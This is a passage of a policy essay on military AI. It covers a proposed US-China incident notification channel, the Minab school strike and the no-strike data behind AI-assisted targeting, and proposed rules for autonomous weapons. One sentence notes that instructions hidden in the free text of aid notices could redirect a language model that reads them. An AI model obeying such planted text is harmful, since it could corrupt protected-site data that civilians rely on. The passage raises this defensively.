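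Theft is a much harder case. Karson and Koh include the theft of a model by a third party among the shared risks, and Washington and Beijing may both fear a powerful model in the hands of criminals. But a notice that thieves were hiding an advanced American model on certain servers would tell Chinese intelligence where to find it. The American government would probably stay quiet and search for the model on its own. It might send a notice once the thieves had begun to use the model against Chinese targets, when the theft was no longer secret and help was urgent.

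The United States may also have to send more notices than it receives. Bessent wants American laboratories to keep their technological lead, and if they do, more of the early incidents with the most capable systems will probably be American. The companies might then become less willing to report failures to their own government, because the information could reach Beijing. Limiting the form to effects on the recipient would reduce this worry but not remove it, since even a notice with few details can embarrass a company if it leaks.

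Beijing could demand concessions in return for its cooperation, as Karson and Koh acknowledge it has done with earlier arrangements. They think the best protection is for both governments to fear roughly the same things, and they see some signs of this. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos, a powerful AI model, seems to have shifted the Trump administration towards closer oversight. In China, a 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and Xi has spoken of "technological loss of control". Shared fear is a reasonable basis for a channel, but either government may also be afraid to admit that an accident has happened.

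A dishonest government could abuse the channel by launching an attack and announcing a malfunction to buy a few hours. It could also invent an incident to see which systems the other side shuts down, which would show what that side considers most important. Better evidence makes the first trick harder, as the calculation shows, and a log would leave a record that the liar would have to explain later. A more reliable protection is a rule that recipients block the intruder, disconnect what they need to and otherwise defend themselves exactly as they would have without the notice, letting it influence only whether they retaliate. A false notice would then delay a counterattack by some hours, which is much less harmful than lowering the defences.

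## No-strike data in AI-assisted targeting

Armies can prevent some AI failures before governments need an incident channel, by making sure that their targeting software has the right locations for schools and hospitals. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, American missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab, killing more than 100 children. US intelligence records still listed the school as a military building.

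### How the software uses the lists

A decision-support system proposes or ranks targets for a human to act on. The main American one is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. In a video from March 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, showed Maven picking out possible targets and moving them into a workflow for commanders to consider. According to ABC 17 News, he said staff used to do this in eight or nine separate systems.

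Besides live data such as drone video and radar, a system like this needs reference data. The American target database has a record for each known installation, with an identifying number, a location and a code for its function. The no-strike list has similar records for protected places. Little is public about how Maven uses that list, but in the basic check, once someone picks an aim point, the program looks for protected places within a set distance and warns the planner if it finds any.

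Lewis describes a second list that planners should check, the restricted target list. It holds lawful military targets that need extra care, such as an arms store near a clinic. If a target is on this list, planners might use a smaller bomb, attack from another direction or wait until night.

A no-strike check is only as good as its records. An old entry was usually right once, but the software can't show that a barracks has become a school unless someone updates the record or adds new evidence. A missing entry is harder to notice, because the search gives the same result for an empty field as for a town whose hospital nobody recorded.

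Wrong matches happen when the program fails to connect two records of the same place. Names are unreliable because English-language reports spell the Minab school's name in at least three ways. Coordinates can also be wrong. A search within 100 metres would have missed the Idlib health centre that was listed about 240 metres from its real position. A search within 500 metres would have found it, but in a city that radius would produce warnings for almost every target, and planners would soon learn to dismiss them.

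### The school in Minab

Missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school, which stood next to an Iranian Revolutionary Guards naval base, in the first hours of the war. It was a Saturday, the first day of Iran's school week. Families were hurrying back to fetch their children, according to The Independent's *Old intelligence and AI?* (2026). Most counts put the dead at 150 to 175, at least 123 of them children. Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 teachers, according to KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*.

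The evidence that the United States fired the missiles is very strong. Just Security identifies the weapon as the Tomahawk, a cruise missile that no other country in the war is known to have. Bellingcat located footage of a Tomahawk hitting the naval base next door on the same day, and munitions experts found that photographs of missile fragments were consistent with one. President Trump at first blamed Iran. By 11 March, a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had found the United States at fault, according to officials who spoke to The New York Times and The Washington Post. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried the Post's report.

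The error was in the target data. According to The New York Times (2026), the Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps develop targets, had coded the school building as a military target in the data it passed to CENTCOM, which ran the war. Satellite images show that workers fenced the building off from the base at some point between 2013 and 2016. Workers had also removed the watchtowers, opened three public entrances, painted a sports field on the asphalt and coloured the walls blue and pink. The military label was therefore at least about ten years out of date.

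At least one American analyst had noticed changes at the site and wrote a note about them in 2019, but in a tool that had no link to the target database, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder. The database dates from the 1980s, and its replacement is running late. The military had the right information but stored it where the people choosing targets would not see it, much as it had at Kunduz.

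Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform also included alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior officials passed over them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Common Dreams, summarising the same CNN report, describes messages telling commanders that the intelligence behind the target list was out of date. If the sources are right, the officials could have prevented the strike by checking the entries that the platform had marked as old, even without knowing about the school.

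The school was probably not on a no-strike list, though nobody has publicly established whether it was. American staff built the list largely by searching their own database, and a search for schools would have skipped a building with a military code. A primary school would not normally send its coordinates through an aid agency's notification system either. But the school could have been on the list under a separate record that nobody matched to the target. The military would need to improve its record matching if the school was listed, or its search for schools if it was not.

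The public still lacks the official account that would answer this. The military published its Kunduz report within seven months. According to an Associated Press reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer, the military had evidence almost immediately that something had hit the school in Minab, but more than four months later the Trump administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released its findings. CNN found that the Pentagon had delayed an intelligence review of the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Lawmakers demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon appears not to have released them by early December.

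### What part AI played

The military used AI in the campaign. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said the military relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose the weapons. The Decoder reports that Maven included Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. But there is no public evidence that the software proposed or ranked the school, or had anything to do with its military label.

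Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people for the strike. Semafor explains that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the base at Minab was a fixed site already on file. The site's label was also older than the current generation of AI models, so a chatbot did not create it.

The main opposing claim comes from a Bloomberg investigation published in September, which cites officials involved in the unreleased Pentagon review. They listed overreliance on AI among the causes of the strike, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts. The newsletter *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports Bloomberg's findings, but its headline goes well beyond them.

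Both accounts could be right. People put the wrong label in the database and left it there, and planners may have relied on the software for checks that analysts used to do by hand. "Overreliance" could also mean something narrower, such as that Maven assembled the list and people reviewed it too quickly. The review would have to show which checks the software replaced. Until the Pentagon publishes it, AI's part in the strike remains an allegation from anonymous officials, though the mechanism is plausible.

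The staff cuts are better documented. Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026) reports that in May 2026 lawmakers questioned army leaders about an inspector general's finding that the Pentagon had begun shutting down its legally required programme to reduce civilian harm.

### Less time for each target

AI lets a small staff handle more targets. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that an army corps using Maven did with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. It also quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands CENTCOM, as saying that AI can do in seconds work that took hours or days, while humans still decide what to shoot.

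The software speeds up finding and ranking targets much more than it speeds up finding out what a building is used for. Suppose ten analysts each spend 12 hours a day checking targets, for a total of 120 hours. With 100 targets, they have 72 minutes for each. With 1,000, the number Maven reportedly suggested on the first day in Iran, they have about seven. In that time an analyst can confirm that a target's coordinates match the database, but may not notice an error in the database itself.

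People may also stop checking the software's recommendations closely. The journalist Katrina Manson describes an army targeter who was sceptical of the software at first but later found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little insight into why it had flagged each target (GZERO Media, 2026). One soldier's account does not show how common this is, but it does show that human approval can involve little scrutiny.

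Witnesses made a similar point to members of Congress in Washington on 16 September 2026, warning that human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions that AI shapes and that AI leaves less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). This appears to have been the hearing announced in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. The commission is a House body that cannot send bills to the floor. The witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, a governance institute and a university. None represented the Pentagon or Palantir, so the hearing could air the risks but not establish what had happened at Minab.

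A bipartisan bill would require commanders, for five years, to verify AI-generated targets against a source that does not use AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). This would catch a target the software had made up. It might not have helped at Minab, where the obvious non-AI source was the Defense Intelligence Agency's database, which contained the error. The second source needs to be independent of the first, whether or not it uses AI. A satellite photograph from the previous month would have been a better check than the database.

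### Remedies and how far anyone has tested them

Most of the technical proposals would either put better records into the software or show how old the records are. The table lists each proposal's inputs and outputs.

| Remedy | What goes in | What comes out | Testing so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard notification format | Location, function, dates and a contact, in fixed fields | A record that any army's software can read | Separate formats for each war; no common one when Lewis wrote in 2022 |
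| Notification prototype | An aid group's notice and its choice of recipients | A standard message, a request for a receipt and a permanent record | A working prototype; no known use in a war |
| Tamper-evident log | Every message and lookup, with its time | A history that shows any later change | Part of the prototype; common in other fields |
| Expiry dates | The date when someone last checked an entry | A warning, or a block on using the entry | Warnings existed before Minab; officials reportedly bypassed them |
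| Emblem recognition | Images from an aircraft's camera | An alert that a red cross or red crescent is in view | Australian field experiments |
| Digital emblem | A signed statement that a computer system is protected | Proof of protection that an attacker's software can check | Designs and security analysis; no known military use |

When aid groups send emails, spreadsheets and forms that differ from war to war, someone has to retype or convert them and can make mistakes. A standard format removes that step. Its fixed fields also let a program reject a notice with an obvious error, such as a clinic whose coordinates are in the sea. The program can't catch a plausible error, such as the misplaced health centre in Idlib, unless the sender also confirms the point on a map, as OCHA began asking in 2019.

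Stanford Law School and Lewis, writing for CNA, describe the same prototype. It lets an aid group update its own entries, choose which armies receive them and ask each army to confirm receipt. Stanford presents its adoption as a possibility for future conflicts. USAID, which sponsored the project, has since closed.

Lewis suggests using these notices not only for the no-strike list but also to help analysts judge whether a person they are watching is a threat. Analysts who track a person from the air mostly compare his movements and meetings with data about enemies, which makes innocent behaviour look threatening. In August 2021, Just Security recounts, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, including an aid worker who had loaded water jugs into his car. If analysts could see that the places a suspect visits belong to aid groups, they would have a reason to doubt their suspicion.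 Their screens would need to show civilian sites as readily as enemy ones, but this would not require a new sensor.

The prototype's log uses a blockchain, in which each new entry includes a code computed from the one before, so the codes no longer match if someone alters an old entry. To be useful after an AI-assisted strike, the log would also need to record what the planner's screen showed, which version of the no-strike list the program searched, and who dismissed any warning. Armies have not offered to share such a log, which would contain much secret intelligence.

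Of the remedies, expiry dates most directly address what went wrong at Minab. Suppose the same ten analysts have 120 hours to check 1,000 targets, and that ten entries are wrong, eight of them among the 200 that nobody has reviewed for five years. If expiry dates flagged those 200, the analysts could spend 24 minutes on each, or 80 hours in all, and three minutes on each of the rest. The entries most likely to be wrong would get more than three times as much time as before. These numbers are invented, but spending more time on old entries helps whenever they are wrong more often than new ones.

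An expired target entry should become unusable until someone checks it again, but an expired no-strike entry should stay in force, because a hospital does not lose its protection when an aid group forgets to renew a form. The block on expired targets has to be hard to override. At Minab, the alerts reportedly appeared and senior officials went ahead anyway. Unlike a warning, a block would not allow this unless someone with authority signed for it by name.

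Software that recognises a red cross or red crescent would give crews a last chance to notice a protected building. Lewis reports that the Australian military has tried it in field experiments. The software would alert the operator or the chain of command and leave the decision to them. But it can only recognise an emblem that the camera picks up. In Iraq in 2003, American pilots using infrared sensors attacked friendly vehicles because the orange panels that marked them did not show up on the sensors. The software would not have flagged the Minab school, which was not a medical site.

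The Red Cross's digital emblem addresses a different danger, cyberattacks on hospitals. The International Committee of the Red Cross has been developing the idea since 2020 to mark hospitals' servers and networks, so that military hackers know not to attack them. In 2023 the computer scientists Felix Linker and David Basin published a design called ADEM, in which a protected organisation signs a digital statement and authorities such as governments can vouch for it. An attacker's software can check the signature without revealing that it is looking for targets, which matters because hackers would be unlikely to use a check that exposed them. Linker and Basin analysed the design's security against an adversary who controls the network. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, has since set up a working group on digital emblems.

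The emblem does not give a bomber a hospital's location, but a signed statement could include a building's coordinates as easily as a server's address. Targeting software could then reject any notice whose signature did not match.

### Which failures software can fix

Of the four failures in the earlier cases, software is best at fixing the one where information never reaches the people who fire. Linking the analyst's 2019 note to the target database would have taken a modest amount of programming. Software can also make people less likely to ignore the data if it blocks a strike until someone has dealt with the warning and records who did.

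AI could also speed up the response to a call made during an attack. At Kunduz, a program with the gunship's aim point and the list of hospitals could have matched the two in seconds. Someone would still have to answer the phone and have the authority to stop the attack.

Software cannot stop a commander who wants to hit hospitals. A complete list in a standard format is easier for him to misuse than a collection of emails, because a targeting program can read it directly. Clinics facing such a commander would need the prototype's option to choose who receives their notices.

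### Forged entries and blank spaces

An armed group could register an arms store as a clinic. A signature shows who sent the notice and a log shows when, but neither shows whether there are patients inside. Lewis notes that an unscrupulous party may likewise paint a red cross on a roof to deter an attack. He also wants each no-strike entry to include a contact at the organisation, so that an army with doubts can question somebody there first. Armies should expect a few false entries and investigate them one at a time, because a commander who dismisses the whole list over one fake clinic endangers all the real ones.

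Tampering inside the database could do more damage than a false notice. An intruder who deleted a hospital's entry, or changed its coordinates by a few hundred metres, might cause a strike on the hospital that the army would have to explain. Signed entries help because the software can refuse any change that the original sender did not sign. Where a language model reads the notices, someone could also hide instructions to the model in free text, such as the description of a warehouse. Fixed fields leave less room for this.

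Aid workers already see planners treat places missing from notification lists as fair targets, and software could also worsen this problem. A map with protected sites in red suggests that everything else is safe to hit. Lewis notes that no-strike lists are never complete, and the program's wording should reflect this. Instead of a green tick, it could display "No protected site on file within 200 metres; list updated three days ago", which gives a planner a reason to look again.

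An army could also use AI to fill gaps in its no-strike data. Its targeting software could search public maps, directories and recent satellite images for schools and clinics, and send the results to an analyst. Even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the Minab school, according to a Reuters finding cited by Semafor. Such a search would be much less likely to find a clinic in a basement that has taken down its sign.

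## Rules for autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone activates it. An officer planning a strike can phone someone about a doubtful building, but the weapon has only its stored data, its sensors and any communication link its makers built in. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), armies already use such weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision. The paper warns that armies are loosening the limits on where they use these weapons and what they target.

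### What the law already requires

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The law of armed conflict applies to them as it does to any other weapon, and governments agree on this. Its duties fall on people, so a commander who launches an autonomous weapon has the same duties to civilians as one who orders an air strike.

Two provisions of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions matter most here. Article 36 requires states to review whether a new weapon would be lawful. Article 57 requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The United States never ratified the protocol, though it accepts many of its rules as binding custom.

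The duty to cancel a mistaken attack under Article 57 depends on someone being able to notice the mistake and act on it. With an autonomous weapon, the last human decision may come hours before the explosion. A commander could argue that cancelling was not feasible because the weapon had no radio link. The law is unclear on whether the commander should have launched a weapon without one. Supporters of a treaty want to close gaps like this.

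### The Pentagon's directive

The main American rules are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon reissued in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They can exercise that judgement at launch, so a human does not have to approve every shot.

Under the 2023 text, an autonomous weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get input from an operator. Developers must test it in realistic conditions, and senior officials must review most new types before development and again before use. Supervised systems that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles are exempt, and the deputy defence secretary can waive the reviews in an emergency.

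The directive's time limit depends on the commander's intentions, not the age of the target data, so a commander who intends a six-hour patrol may launch one with a week-old target list. The directive is also only a Pentagon policy, so a defence secretary can rewrite it without Congress. The current administration wants to move faster. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that Trump's 2025 National Security Strategy promises American dominance in autonomous weapons and that Hegseth issued a memo on accelerating military AI in January 2026.

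### The Geneva talks

Governments discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which states can add protocols on particular weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. They adopted their latest protocol in 2003 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

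In 2023 the parties asked a group of government experts to draw up "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). This wording let states that wanted a treaty work on the same text as states that opposed one. The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

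The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon as weapons and technical components that together can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by their human operator. Aurel Sari, in EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), argues that this leaves the weapon's boundaries unclear. Earlier drafts covered only components that were "functionally integrated", whereas the new wording could include a loose network in which one sensor finds a target, a program assesses it and a distant launcher fires. The parts that make up the weapon might change from one attack to the next. On that reading, software such as Maven could become part of an autonomous weapon whenever an army let a drone fire based on its output without an operator intervening.

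None of the strikes in the earlier cases clearly involved an autonomous weapon, because people chose the targets at Kunduz, in Yemen and in Gaza, and apparently at Minab too. New rules for autonomous weapons would therefore not have covered these strikes, but an army that automated the same decisions would build the same errors into its weapons.

*Rolling text* (2025), a December draft from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), shows what the rules might contain. It would forbid using a weapon whose effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires. It also states that countries should limit the types of target and the duration, area and number of attacks, make sure that the weapon can be deactivated in time, and prevent it from changing its own mission significantly without human involvement. Most of the practical measures use "should",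 which is weaker than "must".

On 29 October 2026, a committee of the UN General Assembly called on the CCW to start negotiations, by 163 votes to 5 with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. Ahead of the November conference, Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, had proposed 15 days of negotiation in each of 2027 and 2028, to end in a draft protocol.

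The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November with a weaker mandate. States agreed "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may have no legal force, according to the Guardian's account in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). They gave the experts two years (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, November 2026). The Guardian blamed Russian objections. The United States also opposed a specific mandate for binding rules, according to a Swiss report reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). Under the consensus rule, either country's objection was enough to block such a mandate.

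The Swiss foreign ministry called the result a significant step forward, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it the lowest common denominator. It is some progress that the experts will now draft an instrument, since their previous task was to list what one might contain. But the governments that refused a treaty in November can refuse again in 2028.

### What each side wants

The United States wants something closer to guidelines. It argues that existing law governs autonomous weapons, and its position hardened during 2026, as Le Poidevin reported for Reuters. In September it formally approached at least six governments to win support for its view of the draft. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2025 that autonomous weapons might pose less risk to civilians than conventional ones (Cyprus Mail, *Nations meet at UN for killer robot talks as regulation lags*, 2025).

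Russia also prefers voluntary guidelines, and Reuters reports that India and Turkey do too. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey said that the experts' references to human judgement and control create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control.

China's position is harder to place. Amnesty International grouped it in 2025 with the countries that prefer national guidelines or existing law, but it was not among the five that voted no in October 2026. In a 2022 paper for the Geneva talks, China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described as lethal, indiscriminate, without human control at any stage, impossible to stop and able to learn beyond human expectations. Few armies would want a weapon with all of these features, so the ban would restrict very little. Yang reports in *‘Machine warfare is coming’* that Zhou Bo, a retired Chinese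 colonel, argued at a Beijing event that China and the United States should lead the rule-making and not wait for Europe.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama are among the states that want a treaty, and they asked for one to be negotiated within a year. Midway through the November conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 supporters. They want binding safeguards for meaningful human control.

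The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) endorses the experts' draft as a basis for negotiation but asks for two additions that would set more specific limits. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people, because a machine may fail to recognise someone who is wounded or surrendering. The other would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A civilian bus used to carry soldiers, by contrast, may have returned to ordinary use by the time a weapon strikes it.

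The restriction to military objects appeared in earlier drafts but was later dropped. It would have ruled out using an autonomous weapon against most of the targets in the earlier cases, including the building at Kunduz, the car at Abs and the World Central Kitchen vehicles, which attackers considered military because of who was supposedly using them. It would not have protected the school at Minab, which the American database listed as part of a naval base.

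The Pentagon's argument that machines could be safer has some merit. A weapon that compared every aim point with an onboard list would have made a check that the Kunduz crew could not, but it would still have hit the Minab school. The United States is also right that unclear law did not cause these strikes, since everyone already agreed that hospitals and schools were off limits. This is an argument against a treaty that only repeats existing law, but not against one that sets out what armies must do before, during and after an attack.

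### "Major military actions"

On 20 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described on CNBC what Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen the day before. AsiaOne quoted him giving three different standards: humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" ("SI" is the administration's term for advanced AI), SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved.

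Taken literally, "any military decisions" would cover a ship's automatic gun firing at an incoming missile, a defence neither navy is likely to give up. "Major" presumably exempts such defences, but it distinguishes attacks by size, which does not determine the danger to civilians. Hardly any commander would call the attack on the Kunduz hospital or the World Central Kitchen convoy a major military action. The American campaign against Iran certainly was one, but a human launched it, so the pledge would not have ruled out the strike on the Minab school either.

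"Involved" is also a weak requirement, because an officer who switches on a hundred drones and then leaves them unsupervised has been involved. A government could argue, as it could with the incident channel, that a simpler program does not count as "SI".

The two countries had made a narrower promise before. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and the Chinese account of the meeting repeated the point. The promise covers one kind of decision, which a handful of people can make, so it needs no qualifier like "major". Its word "control" is also stronger than "involved". Neither leader was giving up anything he wanted, since no president wants software to start a nuclear war. A commander using drones where communications are jammed could gain a good deal by removing human control, especially if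 he suspects the enemy already has. Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, called this a "prisoner's dilemma", according to Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI*.

Neither promise is easy to check. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) recount how inspectors under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles could tell a banned Soviet SS-20 from a permitted SS-25 by measuring neutrons from the warheads. They argue that AI has no equivalent measurement. A drone that waits for a human's approval looks the same as one that doesn't, and a software update can remove the approval step overnight.

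The nuclear promise also has a gap, because it covers the decision but not the information behind it. A president who personally made a decision based on a false AI-written warning would still have kept the promise. American officers came close to making a similar mistake with conventional forces in spring 2026, when they planned a response to an AI-generated report about a Chinese ship.

### Why a human approver is not enough

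Humans approved the strikes at Kunduz and in Gaza. At Kunduz the ground force commander shared the crew's mistake, so asking for confirmation would have added nothing. At Deir ez-Zor nearly everyone in an operations centre shared a mistake, and the analyst who doubted it could not reach the people deciding.

The World Central Kitchen attack shows that an approver can stop a strike, but also that staff can bypass the approver. Higher command's refusal prevented a strike at the warehouse, but minutes later the brigade fired without the approval its rules required.

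To catch an error, an approver needs an independent source, enough time to check it, and the power to refuse. A planner who sees only a target's coordinates, a confidence score and an approval button has no independent source and probably little time. The experts' December 2025 draft calls for states to reduce "automation bias", the habit of trusting a machine's suggestion, but it is hard to train people out of this habit if they see nothing on the screen that would make them doubt the suggestion.

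Human approval has some value because it leaves someone to hold responsible and slows an attack down. But an army could require it for every weapon and still repeat every strike in the earlier cases. The five duties below concern the information and the means of correction, and would be useful whether or not a person approves each shot.

### Loading current data before launch

An army would have to load the latest list of protected sites in the area onto the weapon and block any attack on a listed site until a human had reviewed the attack. The 2015 American airstrike on a hospital in Kunduz shows the need for this rule, and the United States later adopted a similar one for crewed aircraft.

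Minab shows that a list can be current and still wrong. Even an accurate list lags behind events. OCHA updated its list in Yemen every two weeks, with a two-day delay after each update, so a new clinic would have waited about nine days on average to be listed. A weapon loaded with the latest list on the morning of an attack could still have no record of the clinic.

Officers may object that the enemy could recover a crashed drone and read the list, or learn which buildings to hide in. But a weapon needs only the outlines of places to avoid in the area it will fly over, without names or descriptions, and the army can encrypt them. Many hospitals are already on public maps, but the staff of a hidden clinic should be able to keep its location off the weapon.

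### Limiting how long a weapon may act on it

Protected-site data should also have a time limit that keeps running while a weapon is in flight. The World Central Kitchen case supports a short limit, because the brigade's information about who was with the convoy went out of date within minutes.

If a protected vehicle travels at speed v and a weapon must stay a distance r away, the vehicle's last known position is useful for about r/v. At 30 kilometres an hour, a convoy covers the 1.5 kilometres of leeway in OCHA's guidance for Syria and Iraq in three minutes. A weapon could instead treat the whole notified route as protected, but a strip extending 1.5 kilometres on each side would take up a quarter to a half of the width of the Gaza Strip, and no army fighting there would accept it. In practice, attacks on vehicles near an aid route need live position data or a human who can get it.

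Fresh data does not help people or programs that misread it, as the analysts watching the camp at Deir ez-Zor did.

The military objection to a time limit is serious, because some of these weapons are useful for their ability to wait. An enemy who knows that a drone must leave after 20 minutes will stay indoors until it does. Jamming may also block updates. The limit could therefore vary with the place and the target. A weapon searching for warships in the open sea could operate for many hours on old data, because hospitals are not set up there. One searching a town for vehicles should have only minutes, after which it should turn back or hold its fire.

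### A stop that an outside call can reach

Somebody must be able to call off an attack by an autonomous weapon, and the people under attack must be able to reach that person. A phone call eventually stopped the bombing at Deir ez-Zor, but at Kunduz MSF had no phone number that reached the aircraft.

The December 2025 draft would not guarantee this, because it calls for a weapon that can be deactivated in time "and/or" can destroy or disable itself. A drone with a self-destruct timer and no radio would satisfy that wording, but no one could deactivate it in response to a surgeon's phone call.

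A fast attack can end before a stop takes effect. The drones in Gaza hit all three World Central Kitchen vehicles within about four minutes, less time than MSF needed to get any answer at Kunduz. A stop helps in a long attack, or when many weapons share one mistake and most have not yet fired. It does not help against an attacker who knows what he is hitting, like the Russian pilots who kept bombing the SDF in September 2017.

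Commanders will worry that an enemy could jam or hijack the link, or halt every attack by falsely reporting hospitals. Calls should therefore go to a duty officer, never directly to the weapon. The officer can check the caller's location against the no-strike list and pause that one attack for a few minutes while finding out more. The delay does much less harm than needlessly killing civilians. If jamming cuts off contact with a weapon over a town, the weapon should break off its attack by default. An army that needs a weapon able to carry on alone in radio silence could use it only against warships, radars and similar targets, a restriction close to the Red Cross's proposal.

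### Logs for investigators

An autonomous weapon can record, as no pilot can, the images it took, the version of the list it carried, the rule that let it fire and every command it received. Such a record would have helped settle the argument over the roof markings on MSF's cholera centre in Abs. According to the ICRC, the experts asked for traceability and explainability in their draft report.

A record of inputs does not always explain a decision, as Mark Binskin found with the silent drone video from Gaza. With an AI system, investigators could likewise replay the same images through the same software and confirm that it fires again, yet still not know what in the picture set it off. Fujimoto and Benz note that methods for reading a neural network's internals are not yet good enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept. Replaying the event with small changes, such as a red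 crescent added to the roof, would often be more informative.

Armies will refuse to publish these files, with some reason, because they reveal what a sensor can see and how a unit fights. But investigators don't need the files to be public. Israel let a foreign officer watch its video, and an army could likewise show its files to an agreed examiner while sending outsiders a digital fingerprint of them on the day of the strike.

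### An inquiry after every strike on a notified site

The inquiry into the Kunduz strike led to a fix within months. In Gaza, MSF waited two years to learn that information about its guest house had not reached the troops who fired on it in February 2024. If someone had investigated within weeks, the military would have had a chance to correct the fault before it recurred in the strike on World Central Kitchen.

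A duty to investigate achieves little by itself. The Saudi-led coalition investigated the 2016 strike on an MSF site in Abs, Yemen, then bombed another in the same town less than two years later. Limiting the duty to notified sites is also too narrow, because the school in Minab had probably never notified anyone. It would be better to include every hospital, school and aid site, notified or not. The December 2025 draft calls for effective internal mechanisms to investigate incidents that may involve violations of the law, but it lets the army that fired decide which incidents qualify and investigate them itself.

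A small permanent staff could handle the workload, which is the usual objection. An army in a large war may carry out hundreds of strikes a day, but strikes on notified sites are much rarer. Journalists and aid groups recorded 69 in Syria over a little more than four years, or about one every three weeks, and Israel's team took three days to report on the World Central Kitchen attack. The staff could keep up even if the true number was several times higher.

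Autonomous weapons make this duty more urgent. If a program misidentifies a hospital, every weapon running the same version is likely to make the same mistake in the same conditions, possibly that afternoon, whereas a tired crew's mistake may well end with that crew. Investigators would first need to find out which other weapons have the fault. Until they know, the commander should ground any that might have it wherever there may be civilians, as airlines ground an aircraft type after an unexplained crash.
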